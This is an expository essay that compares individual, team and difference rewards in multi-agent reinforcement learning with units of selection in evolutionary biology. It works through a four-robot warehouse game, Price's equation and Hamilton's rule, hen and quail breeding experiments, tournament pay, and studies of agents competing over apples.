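# Individual and Team Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Choice of the Unit of Selection

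## Learning agents, reward and the unit of selection

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn at the same time, by trial and error, in a shared environment. Each program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high scores become more likely, without ever being shown the right action. Besides deciding what to score, as with a single program, the designer must decide whose results count toward each program's score. For example, a delivery robot can be rewarded for its own deliveries, for those of the whole team, or for its estimated contribution to the team's result. This choice can determine whether the robots help one another, get in one another's way or stop working.

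Evolutionary biology has a question of the same form. Natural selection preserves what succeeds, but what succeeds might be a gene, an organism or a group of organisms, and a trait that helps an organism may harm its group. The unit of selection is the entity whose success determines what survives and spreads. Animal breeders face this choice in practice, since they can breed from the best animals or the best groups.

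An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them, usually by giving each available action a probability, and learning means adjusting that rule. The reward is the number the agent receives after acting. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes each agent's local policy, which depends only on what that agent has seen and done, from the joint policy, which is the set of all local policies. Amato calls a problem "cooperative" when all the agents share a single reward. This convention is common, but it fixes in advance whose success counts. A designer with one goal for the team can still give agents different rewards if that serves the goal better.

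The designer wants the team to maximise a number called the team output, written G. Under individual reward, each agent receives a score for its own results only. Under team reward, every agent receives the same score, set by G. Under a difference reward, an agent receives G minus what G would have been if that agent had been absent or had taken some default action.

Many current methods adjust the policy by following a policy gradient. The program estimates how a small increase in each of the policy's adjustable numbers would affect the expected reward, then changes all the numbers slightly to raise it. In the simplest case, the agent makes a single choice from a short list of actions. It keeps a preference score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, in simple two-player games, the gradient changes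 the preference for an action in proportion to the action's probability multiplied by its payoff minus the agent's average payoff.

A single agent can treat everything outside itself as a fixed environment. In a game with several learners, the environment includes the other agents. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that matches the concepts of game theory with those of reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out that the single-agent view is exact while the other agents keep their policies fixed but fails once they learn. An action that earned a high reward earlier may earn a low one later because a teammate's policy has changed.

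### The four-robot game

In a simple example of the choice of reward, four robots share a warehouse floor. In each round, every robot picks one of three actions without knowing what the others will pick. A robot that hauls earns 2 and does not affect the others' earnings. A robot that clears the aisles earns nothing but raises the earnings of each other robot by 1. A robot that blocks the aisles for its own use earns 3 and lowers the earnings of each other robot by 1. Team output is the sum of the four robots' earnings.

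| Action | Own earnings | Effect on each of the other three | Added to team output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haul | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clear | 0 | +1 | 3 |
| Block | 3 | −1 | 0 |

These effects are additive, so G is 2 for every haul plus 3 for every clear. If all four robots haul, G is 8. If all four clear, each earns 3 from its teammates' work and G is 12. If all four block, each earns 3 and loses 3 to the others, so G is 0.

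Suppose that in a mixed round two robots haul, one clears and one blocks. The haulers end with 2 each, since the clearer's help and the blocker's harm cancel. The blocker collects its own 3 plus 1 from the clearer, which makes 4. The clearer ends with −1. Team output is 7. The clearer contributed the most to this total despite earning the least, while the blocker earned the most and made no net contribution. Whatever the others do, a robot earns the most by blocking, less by hauling and the least by clearing, and the order is reversed for team output.

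In this game, nothing carries over from one round to the next, and the agents' contributions add together, which makes them easy to separate. Credit assignment (working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result) is therefore far easier than in most real tasks.

### What a unit of selection is

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of what selection requires in *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. The members of a population must vary, different variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and there must be heredity, which Lewontin framed as a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to later generations. The population evolves while these conditions hold.

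The conditions can be met with any mechanism of inheritance, including cultural transmission as well as genes. They can also be met without scarcity: two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Even molecules can meet them. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues placed RNA in a solution with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, the variants passed their sequences on to their copies, and some were copied faster than others, so the molecules met all of the conditions, and they evolved. One mutant tolerated a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, against 4.1 for the original; without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

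Lewontin's list applies equally to whole populations if "individual" is replaced with "population" throughout. But researchers have long disputed how much selection among groups has mattered in nature.

The phrase "unit of selection" has also caused confusion because it covers more than one question. Following the philosopher David Hull, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates the question of what gets copied (the replicator) from the question of which entity interacts with the environment and succeeds or fails there (the interactor). Training the robots preserves and modifies policies under every reward rule. Switching from individual to team reward changes the entity whose success guides those modifications, so the parallel with biology is about interactors.

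### Why reward resembles fitness

A policy that gives some probability to several actions has variation. It has something like heredity, because each update starts from the previous update's probabilities. Reward supplies the differential success. A theorem makes this more than a loose comparison with natural selection.

Evolutionary game theory describes selection with the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

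Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, uᵢ is that strategy's payoff and ū is the population's average payoff. A strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. When the equation is applied to a learning agent, xᵢ is the probability that the agent picks action i.

Suppose all four robots start by choosing each action with probability 1/3, and each learns from its own reward. The effects of teammates' clearing and blocking then cancel on average, so a robot's expected reward is 2 from hauling, 0 from clearing and 3 from blocking. The average is 5/3, which puts blocking 4/3 above average, hauling 1/3 above and clearing 5/3 below. Each difference is multiplied by the action's probability of 1/3, so the probability of blocking initially rises at a rate of 4/9, that of hauling rises at 1/9, and that of clearing falls at 5/9.

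Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, showed that a simple learner ends up following the replicator equation even though the equation is not built into its learning rule. They applied a learning model from 1950s psychology to games. In the version now known as Cross learning, the designer rescales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. After each round, the agent raises the probability x of the action it took by α·u·(1 − x), where u is the rescaled payoff and α is a small step size, and reduces the probability of every other action by the fraction α·u.

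In the four-robot game, a robot's payoff ranges from −3 (it clears while the rest block) to 6 (it blocks while the rest clear), so an ordinary payoff of 3 from blocking becomes two thirds on a scale from 0 to 1. With α at 0.1, one such round raises the probability of blocking from 0.333 to 0.378 and lowers each of the others to 0.311. A round of clearing would also have raised the probability of clearing, but by less. The rule reinforces whatever the agent just did, and comparison with the average enters only because the probabilities must sum to one. Averaged over the agent's random choices, an action's probability gains α·xᵢ·uᵢ·(1 − xᵢ) from the rounds in which the agent takes it and loses α·xᵢ times the sum of xⱼ·uⱼ over the other actions in the remaining rounds. The net expected change is α·xᵢ·(uᵢ − ū), which is the replicator equation in small steps.

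Individual rounds are still noisy, but Börgers and Sarin proved that the noise averages out as the step size goes to zero, so the path of learning converges to the replicator path over any fixed, finite period. The restriction to finite periods matters. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a Cross learner stops changing once its policy is certain of one action, which in Lewontin's terms means it has run out of variation. Other learning rules avoid this. Garrido-Merchán records that one form of Q-learning (a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth) has as its limit the replicator equation plus a mutation term, which comes from the agent's continued exploration.

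The match is less exact for the methods now in common use. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that the ordinary policy gradient gives a "warped" version of the replicator equation, while a variant called the natural gradient reproduces it precisely. The ordinary gradient scales each change in preference by the action's probability, and converting preferences into probabilities scales it by that probability again, so a good action that the agent rarely tries can spread much more slowly than the replicator equation predicts. But the general tendency remains, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a replicator-type drift in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method for training language models. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. When the scores contain no errors, probability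 moves from answers below the average to answers above it.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tested the resemblance between reinforcement learning and natural selection on language models. They derived the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average level of a trait across generations, for reinforcement learning. For a trait that can be read off a model's output, the change in its average level equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model came to follow almost every wrong suggestion in later tests, and the covariance estimates tracked the change closely.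 The equation follows from algebra and holds for any shift in probabilities, so the close fit does not prove that training is a kind of evolution. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that a habit nobody rewarded can spread because it tends to accompany what was rewarded, as traits do under natural selection.

In biology, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) make the reverse comparison in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, analysing selection as a learning algorithm. They measure its inefficiency by regret, a standard quantity in learning theory. Here regret is the growth a lineage loses, relative to a fixed reference population in the same environments, because selection works gradually.

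### Whose success?

The replicator equation takes the payoff, uᵢ, as given. In nature the payoff comes from survival and reproduction, whereas in a training run the designer specifies it.

The earlier calculation used each robot's own earnings as the reward. This one uses team output, G, with the same starting policy and learning rule. The teammates' contribution to G does not depend on the robot's choice, so it cancels when each action is compared with the average. That leaves 2 for hauling, 3 for clearing and 0 for blocking. The average is again 5/3, but clearing is now 4/3 above it and blocking is 5/3 below. In the long run, the replicator equation leads to all-block and an output of 0 under individual reward, and to all-clear and an output of 12 under team reward. Real learners complicate both outcomes because they must estimate these averages from noisy rounds, but the designer still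 has to decide whose success should change an agent's policy.

Designers can choose a unit of selection without noticing. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied language-model training in which an answer's reward depends on the other answers sampled with it, for instance because of a bonus for variety. They treat the answers as players in a game and ask how much weight the training update gives to an answer's effect on its groupmates' rewards. A weight of 1 amounts to team reward and a weight of 0 to individual reward. GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward. This is harmless when each answer's reward depends on that answer alone, but here it produces a weight of −1/(K − 1) for a group of K answers, so the update favours answers that lower their groupmates' rewards. In the four-robot game, the weight would be −1/3,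 and the update would value a block at 4, a haul at 2 and a clear at −1. The value for clearing is lower than under individual reward.

The effect is large in practice. Gao and Shi's team trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to survey questions, sampling two answers per question. Under GRPO, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Setting the weight to 1, by giving each answer a difference reward, reduced the error to 0.08.

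## Why selection on individuals and on groups can disagree in biology

In the four-robot game, clearing is what biologists call altruism, meaning behaviour that lowers the actor's reproduction and raises others'. Altruism is common in nature. Some animals give alarm calls that put the caller at risk, and workers in many ant and bee colonies raise the queen's young instead of their own. If natural selection preserves whatever reproduces most, such behaviour should disappear, as clearing does when each robot learns from its own earnings.

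Until the 1960s many biologists assumed that selection favoured whatever was good for the group or the species. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made the assumption explicit in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He argued that animals limit their own breeding to keep their numbers within the food supply, and that this restraint evolved because groups without it died out.

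But an animal that ignores the limit leaves more offspring than its restrained neighbours, so unrestrained breeding spreads inside the group, usually faster than whole groups die out. John Maynard Smith examined the problem in 1964 with a model of mice that live in separate haystacks and periodically mix. George Williams, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), argued from parsimony that biologists should not credit a trait to selection among groups if selection among individuals can explain it. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, list the conditions that group selection seemed to need after these critiques: small groups of close relatives, little movement between groups, and whole groups that die out or reproduce at different rates. Many biologists concluded that group selection was too weak to matter.

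W. D. Hamilton had meanwhile proposed another explanation of altruism. An altruist's relatives tend to carry any gene that causes the altruism, so helping them can spread the gene even if the helper has fewer offspring as a result. According to Hamilton's rule, from 1964, the gene spreads if rb > c, where r is the relatedness of actor and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the actor, with benefit and cost both measured in offspring. Full siblings usually have a relatedness of one half, so selection favors helping a sibling if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, note that biologists now define r more broadly, as genetic similarity from any cause. Common descent is by far the most frequent cause.

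Group selection returned in a more modest form in the 1970s. D. S. Wilson described populations that form temporary groups, reproduce and then mix again. Selfish individuals do better than altruists inside every mixed group, but groups with more altruists produce more offspring, and regular mixing stops the selfish type from taking over each group completely. In *Unto Others* (1998), Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober developed this idea into multilevel selection theory, in which selection can act within and between groups at the same time. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, expressed Sober and Wilson's definition of altruism mathematically. Under this definition, an altruist does worse than the other members of any mixed group, and each additional altruist raises the group's total output. Clearers meet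 both conditions when the other robots block. In multilevel selection theory, the outcome depends on whether the effect within groups or the effect between groups is larger.

### Price's equation and eight robots

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory in London, found a way to measure the two effects on one scale. His equation is the one that Soubki and colleagues adapted to language models. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives its general form:

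Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The left side is the change in the average value of a trait z, and w is a parent's number of offspring divided by the population average. The covariance is the part of the change that selection causes, and it is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The remaining term is the change due to systematic differences between parents and their offspring, and it is zero if offspring are exact copies.

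When the population is divided into groups, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + average over groups of the covariance inside each group

W is the average fitness of a group's members, and Z is the average value of their trait. Cov(W, Z) measures whether groups with more of the trait do better than other groups. The other part measures whether members with more of the trait do better than their groupmates in a typical group.

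Suppose eight robots form two groups of four, one with 3 clearers and 1 blocker and the other with 1 clearer and 3 blockers. Each robot leaves copies of itself in proportion to its payoff. Because a robot can't leave a negative number of copies, we add 4 to every payoff in the game. This keeps the differences between robots the same but slows selection. In the group with 3 clearers, each clearer gains 2 from the other clearers and loses 1 to the blocker, which gives 5 after adding 4. The blocker earns 3 of its own and 3 from the clearers, which gives 10 after adding 4.

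| Group | Each clearer | Each blocker | Group average | Clearers' share before | Clearers' share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 clearers, 1 blocker | 5 | 10 | 6.25 | 0.750 | 0.600 |
| 1 clearer, 3 blockers | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | 0.250 | 0.053 |
| Both together | – | – | 5.50 | 0.500 | 0.364 |

The clearers leave 16 of the 44 copies, so their share of the population falls from 0.500 to 0.364, a change of −0.136. Part of this change comes from selection between the groups. Dividing each group's average payoff by the population average of 5.5 gives 1.136 for the group with more clearers and 0.864 for the other. These values are 0.136 above and below the mean of 1, and the groups' shares of clearers are 0.25 above and below the overall share, so the covariance is 0.136 × 0.25 = +0.034. The rest comes from selection inside the groups. The covariance between clearing and payoff inside each group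 is −0.9375, and dividing it by 5.5 gives −0.170. The two parts add up to −0.136. Selection between the groups favours clearing, but selection inside them opposes it five times as strongly.

Now suppose that each group pools its payoffs and every member receives the group's average. A clearer and a blocker in the same group then leave equally many copies, which is the effect of team reward inside each group. The within-group part is therefore zero, and the clearers' share rises by 0.034 to 0.534. The rise is small because equal sharing gives the lone blocker in the better group 6.25 and the lone clearer in the worse group only 4.75.

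### Two accounts of the same change

We can apply Hamilton's rule to the same robots without treating groups as units. A robot that clears instead of blocking gives up 3, so c is 3. It also raises the payoff of each of its three groupmates by 2, from a loss of 1 to a gain of 1, so b is 6. Clearing should therefore spread if relatedness, r, is greater than one half. Relatedness is the share of clearers among the average clearer's groupmates minus the share among the average blocker's groupmates. The rule now uses this statistical definition, so it can be applied even though the robots have no ancestry.

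With the original payoffs, and four robots of each type every time, the result depends on how they are sorted into groups.

| Clearers in the two groups | r | rb − c | Between groups | Within groups | Change in clearers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | −1/3 | −5 | 0 | −0.227 | −0.227 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | −3 | +0.034 | −0.170 | −0.136 |
| 4 and 0 | 1 | +3 | +0.136 | 0 | +0.136 |

In the middle row, both accounts give a result of −0.136 but describe it differently. On average, half of a clearer's groupmates are clearers, and the same is true for a blocker, so r is zero. On Hamilton's account, clearers therefore get no indirect benefit to offset the cost of clearing. Price's division into groups still gives a positive effect between groups.

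Gardner considers the dispute between kin selection and multilevel selection largely resolved. Kin selection divides the covariance between trait and fitness into an individual's effect on itself and the effects of its social partners. Multilevel selection divides the same covariance into between-group and within-group parts. On this view, the two sides argued for decades with little real disagreement. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith proved a related result by describing the same population in two ways. An individualist description lists how many copies each type leaves in each kind of group, such as 5 for a clearer and 10 for a blocker in the group with 3 clearers. A multilevel description lists the group's total output and the clearers' share of it, which are 25 and 0.6 for the same group. Either pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, so the two descriptions make the same predictions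 if they also use the same rule for forming groups.

Sober and Wilson accept that an individualist model can produce correct numbers, but they object that only the multilevel description captures the causes, since altruism spreads because some groups outproduce others. Kramer and Meunier point out that Price's division can also misrepresent the causes. If plants have no effect on their neighbours, a plot that happens to contain more of a fast-growing type will still have higher average growth. The equation will count this as selection between plots, although each plant would have grown the same anywhere. An alternative, contextual analysis, checks whether the group still affects fitness after allowing for the individual's own trait. This avoids the error with the plants but creates another problem, because the method can indicate group selection even when all groups are equally productive.

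A separate objection concerns b and c, which in the general version of Hamilton's rule are slopes obtained by fitting a straight-line model of offspring number to data from one generation. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, observes that the change in the trait has to be known before anyone can fit the model, so the fitted rule predicts nothing new. The slopes can also mislead. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, generated an artificial population in which fitness depended only on the square of a trait. The straight-line version of Price's equation still balanced exactly, but it gave a linear effect of 0.984 where the true value was 0. This problem does not arise in the four-robot example because the robots' effects add, so b and c stay at 6 and 3 however the robots are sorted. They would not stay fixed if an aisle needed two clearers before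 anyone benefited. Van Veelen proposes a family of Hamilton-like rules with extra terms for such effects, from which the researcher chooses the one that fits the case.

Van Veelen argued that kin and multilevel selection are not equivalent. Kramer and Meunier reply that those comparisons set a narrow version of kin selection against a general version of multilevel selection, and that the equivalence holds only between equally general versions. They take more seriously Simon and colleagues' suggestion that the equivalence fails over long periods. Groups split, merge and die out at different times, but Price's equation usually covers one short step and defines a group's fitness as its members' average fitness. That average may be the wrong quantity for studying how many new groups each group founds.

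Even so, few studies reject equivalence outright. Martins and Nomura examined 94 studies of models of group or multilevel selection and found that 68 discussed it. Of these, 12 affirmed it without qualification, 53 attached qualifications and 3 rejected it. One person classified all the studies, so the boundaries between categories are rough, but the counts fit the arguments above. The algebra is sound for a single generation of well-defined groups, and most of the disagreement is about causes or longer periods.

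A breeder, unlike a biologist describing a wild population, chooses which animals reproduce. Selecting the best individual hens and selecting the best cages of hens can put different birds in the next generation, however the breeder prefers to describe selection.

### Breeding from the best hens or the best cages

Suppose a breeder keeps hens in shared cages and breeds from those that lay the most eggs. A hen can reach the top of the ranking by laying well, but also by driving her cagemates from the feed or injuring them, and her egg count does not show which she did. Her daughters may inherit her aggression along with her capacity to lay. Once the flock consists of such daughters, aggression no longer gives any of them an advantage over the rest, but they still injure one another, much as four blocking robots end up with an output of zero. Testing each hen in her own cage would not solve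 the problem, because the records would then not show how she affects other hens.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, that selected families instead. Muir housed each sire's daughters in a shared cage, and kept or rejected the whole family according to the group's performance. Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of such experiments. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement coming by the third. An unselected line, kept in single-bird cages where no hen could attack another, had a mortality of 9.1% in the sixth generation. Muir inferred that trimming the selected birds' beaks, the usual precaution against pecking, would save few further lives.

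Over the same generations, annual eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. This measure divides the number of eggs by the number of hens at the start of the year, including those that later died. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days and the daily rate of laying from 52% to 68%, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. The surviving hens also laid more often, so breeding for the group did not reduce individual productivity.

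Because the unselected birds lived alone, the experiment did not show how they would have fared in the shared cages by the sixth generation. Durham (2009), in *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard*, a news report from the US Department of Agriculture's research service, describes a later, direct comparison involving a gentler line that Muir developed with the biologist Heng-wei Cheng. In shared cages, this line had a mortality of 20%, against 54% for a control line and 89% for a commercial line, and it produced more eggs than either. Durham also reports that more than 20 years of breeding had raised egg production in one commercial line, while deaths from aggression and cannibalism among birds with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold. One would expect this pattern if the breeders had selected for laying and ignored its effects on cagemates, though the history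 is not a controlled experiment.

Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, describe a more direct contrast from earlier research on hens. In lines from the same base population, selecting individual hens worsened survival, while selecting families greatly improved it. They attribute the difference to indirect genetic effects, the effects of one animal's genes on another's performance. A hen from a selected family inherits genes that affect her own laying and lives with cagemates that inherited gentler behaviour. The hens' early response to selection was larger than the parents' measured superiority would allow if each bird's performance depended only on its own genes, and improvement in the cagemates accounts for the excess.

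### Separating kinship from group selection

Muir judged hens by their group's performance and also caged them in families, so his experiment changed two things at once. Muir and Craig (1998), in *Improving animal well-being through genetic selection*, call the procedure a kin selection method. Gardner argues in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* that kin selection and group selection are not interchangeable terms, because kin selection is not a special kind of selection between family groups and can occur without any selection between groups. But choosing between the terms does not settle whether the hens would have improved as much if Muir had selected whole cages of unrelated birds.

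Muir and colleagues varied kinship within cages while breeding Japanese quail, a species prone to aggression and cannibalism, for higher weight at 43 days of age. The young birds grew up in 24 cages of 16 birds. In one treatment, all the birds in a cage had the same father, and in the other, no two did. Feeding the birds once a day from a trough about 15 centimetres long encouraged competition. If a bird died before weighing, the researchers recorded its weight as zero, so that deaths from fighting would count against the families involved. They then ranked individual birds by estimated breeding value, which uses a bird's own records and its relatives' to predict what it will pass on, and bred from the best.

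They repeated the selection in overlapping mini-generations, about five of which make a full generation. Weight rose by 1.30 ± 0.31 grams per mini-generation in the family cages and by 0.13 ± 0.40 grams in the random cages, where the true rate may have been zero. Later in the experiment, mortality from fighting and cannibalism was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the random cages. The weight gains were close to those predicted by the theory of indirect genetic effects, which were 1.8 grams in the family cages and 0.1 grams in the random cages.

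The tenfold difference is strong evidence that the composition of the groups matters, but it does not isolate the effect of kinship. When a bird's relatives are also its cagemates, a breeding value based on relatives' records includes the performance of the cage. Muir and colleagues calculated that their method gave cagemates' performance a weight of 0.23 in the family cages, where 1 would be full group selection, and a weight of zero in the random cages. The family treatment had both related groups and some selection on group performance, while the random treatment had neither. Fully separating the two factors would also require random cages with weight on group performance and family cages without it. The theory predicts that kinship and group selection reinforce each other.

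Other experiments show that selection on groups can work even when the groups are not families. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* reviews work in which Michael Wade formed groups of flour beetles at random and selected the groups for larger or smaller population size. The groups responded in both directions, whereas selection on individuals had no effect. Kinship can still make group selection more effective by making groups differ more from one another, as sorting the eight robots did.

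Although the hen results do not show it, selecting whole families increases inbreeding and the loss of useful genetic variation, because fewer families contribute to the next generation. Muir and colleagues therefore recommend ranking individual birds while raising them in family groups. They also compared the quail results with a companion experiment in which the breeder selected birds on a combined estimate of each bird's genetic effect on its own weight and its effect on its cagemates' weight. Weight rose by 0.52 grams per mini-generation, faster than under individual selection in random cages but slower than in the family cages. Crediting each bird with its effect on others is more direct, but Muir and colleagues note that these effects can be difficult to estimate reliably.

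## Individual reward, competition and sabotage

Individual reward is the simplest rule to apply, because the designer needs no estimate of how the agents affect one another. It is also less noisy than team reward. If all four robots in the warehouse pick actions at random, a robot's best action yields an average of 3 more than its worst under both individual and team reward. Its teammates' choices add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to its own earnings and about 2.2 to team output, so a robot that learns from its own earnings needs fewer than half as many rounds to tell the two actions apart.

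The trouble is that it quickly learns to block. Suppose all four robots start out hauling and switch to blocking one at a time.

| Robots blocking | Each blocker earns | Each hauler earns | Team output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 |

Each robot that switches from hauling to blocking gains 1 and reduces the other three robots' combined reward by 3, so the team loses 2. Once all four block, a robot that goes back to hauling lowers its own reward from 0 to −1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Faster learning brings the robots to this equilibrium sooner, and more training will not get them out of it.

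The robots do this without gaining anything from one another's losses. A robot that blocks others would earn the same 3 in an empty warehouse, and its reward leaves out the harm to them. When agents compete for a scarce resource, however, one can benefit from another's failure. If two robots need the same charging point, disabling one helps the other. Reward by rank creates the same motive even when nothing is scarce, because the designer has made one agent's loss another's gain. Ignored side effects, scarcity and rank often occur together, but they call for different remedies.

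### Reward by rank

Comparing agents with one another cancels out luck that they share, such as a slow day at the warehouse. Suppose the designer rewards each robot with its own earnings minus the average of the other three. Blocking is then worth 4, since it also lowers the others' average by 1, while hauling is worth 2 and clearing is worth −1. Blocking's lead over hauling has therefore grown from 1 to 2. The actions have the same values under GRPO's subtraction of the group average.

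The four rewards also sum to zero in every round. Four haulers produce 8 and four blockers produce nothing, but each agent receives 0 in both cases.

Comparison can encourage sabotage, which means lowering others' results to raise one's own reward or rank. Suppose the game also lets a robot tip over the others' pallets in addition to its usual action, which lowers its own result by 0.5 and each of theirs by 1. Under individual reward the robot loses 0.5, so no robot learns to do this. Under the comparison rule it loses 0.5 but gains 1 from the fall in the others' average, a net gain of 0.5, while the team loses 3.5.

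Economists have studied the same problem in workplaces that use tournaments, which are pay schemes that give the largest prizes to the highest-ranked workers. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that pay by rank can be as efficient as pay by individual output if workers are indifferent to risk. Sabotage undermines this result. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, concluded that when pay depends on relative performance, narrowing the gaps in pay reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm.

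Suppose an act of sabotage costs a worker 1 and raises their chance of winning by 0.2. If the winner earns 10 more than the loser, the sabotage adds 2 to the worker's expected pay, which exceeds its cost. If the gap is 4, it adds only 0.8, which does not. A smaller gap also weakens the incentive for honest effort, and better workers may resent it. Lazear therefore argued for compressing pay somewhat among competing workers, rather than making it equal.

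Shrinking the prize does not carry over directly to learning agents as a remedy. For a worker, the drawbacks of sabotage are separate from the wage, so a smaller prize makes sabotage less worthwhile. The robots' rewards already include those drawbacks, so halving the whole reward would not change how their actions rank. The designer would instead have to subtract a smaller fraction of the others' average reward from each robot's own. Tipping pallets is no longer worthwhile once that fraction is below one half. Blocking still earns more than hauling even when the fraction is zero, because the problem comes from ignored side effects rather than from comparison.

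Breeding only from the top-laying hens is also reward by rank.

### Competition over apples

Blocking is a single action, but most real conflicts involve a series of actions that agents have to learn. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied such conflicts in two simple video games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In a social dilemma, all agents would do better by cooperating, but each has an incentive to act selfishly, either to exploit the others or to avoid being exploited. Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each action, and learned only from its own reward.

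In Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each, and every apple grows back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a set time. Firing earns no reward, so an agent benefits only by having the apples to itself while its rival is gone. Leibo and colleagues varied the regrowth time and the length of the removal, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and measured how often they fired while both were in play. Agents fired often when apples were scarce or removals were long. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, agents had little reason to fire.

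In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. The wolves made more joint captures as this bonus or the distance increased. They either met first and then hunted together, or one wolf found the prey and waited for the other. Each wolf learned from its own reward, so separate rewards do not prevent cooperation if cooperating increases each agent's reward.

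To see what kind of dilemma the agents faced, Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones and recorded the average scores. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each agent scores higher by attacking, whether or not the other attacks. Wolfpack also produced some. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers think this is because hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone, so larger networks helped agents learn whichever difficult behaviour their rewards favoured. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were also more aggressive in Gathering, where the benefit of removing a rival comes later.

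In Gathering, the apples always grow back, but in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), regrowth depended on how many apples the agents left nearby. An empty spot had a 10% chance per step of growing an apple if more than four apples were nearby, a 1% chance if there were only one or two, and no chance if there were none. Twelve agents, again deep Q-networks with separate rewards, shared the map. One hit from a beam removed an agent for 25 steps. The researchers tracked four measures because no single score describes such a group: efficiency (total apples collected), sustainability (how late in the game, on average, agents collected apples), equality of the agents' totals, and peace (how little time agents spent removed).

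Training went through three phases. For about 900 games, the agents wandered, collected apples as they met them and gradually stopped firing. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map early in each game. At the low point, around game 1,500, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. After that they learned to shoot one another, at first only when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful. Peace declined, but efficiency recovered to slightly above its starting level because removed agents could not harvest, which gave the apples time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the final policies were much less sustainable.

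Attacks on other agents can raise team output if the agents would otherwise exhaust a shared resource. But each agent learned from its own reward, so it had no reason to limit its attacks to the amount that helped the group most. Late in training, an agent got a higher return from a policy of shooting than from a peaceful one, whatever the others did, but the group's average return was highest when seven of the players were peaceful. The gains could also be very unequal. In maps divided into walled regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the apples for a long time.

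*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared individual reward with a reward shared by the whole team in nine games. The agents learned through proximal policy optimization, a newer policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. Individual reward produced the lower total in all nine games. In an open map with regrowing apples, the average return was 67 under individual reward and 420 under team reward. In Clean Up, apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clean a river, which earns them nothing. The returns there were 0 and 970. The gap was narrowest in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where the returns were 144 and 227.

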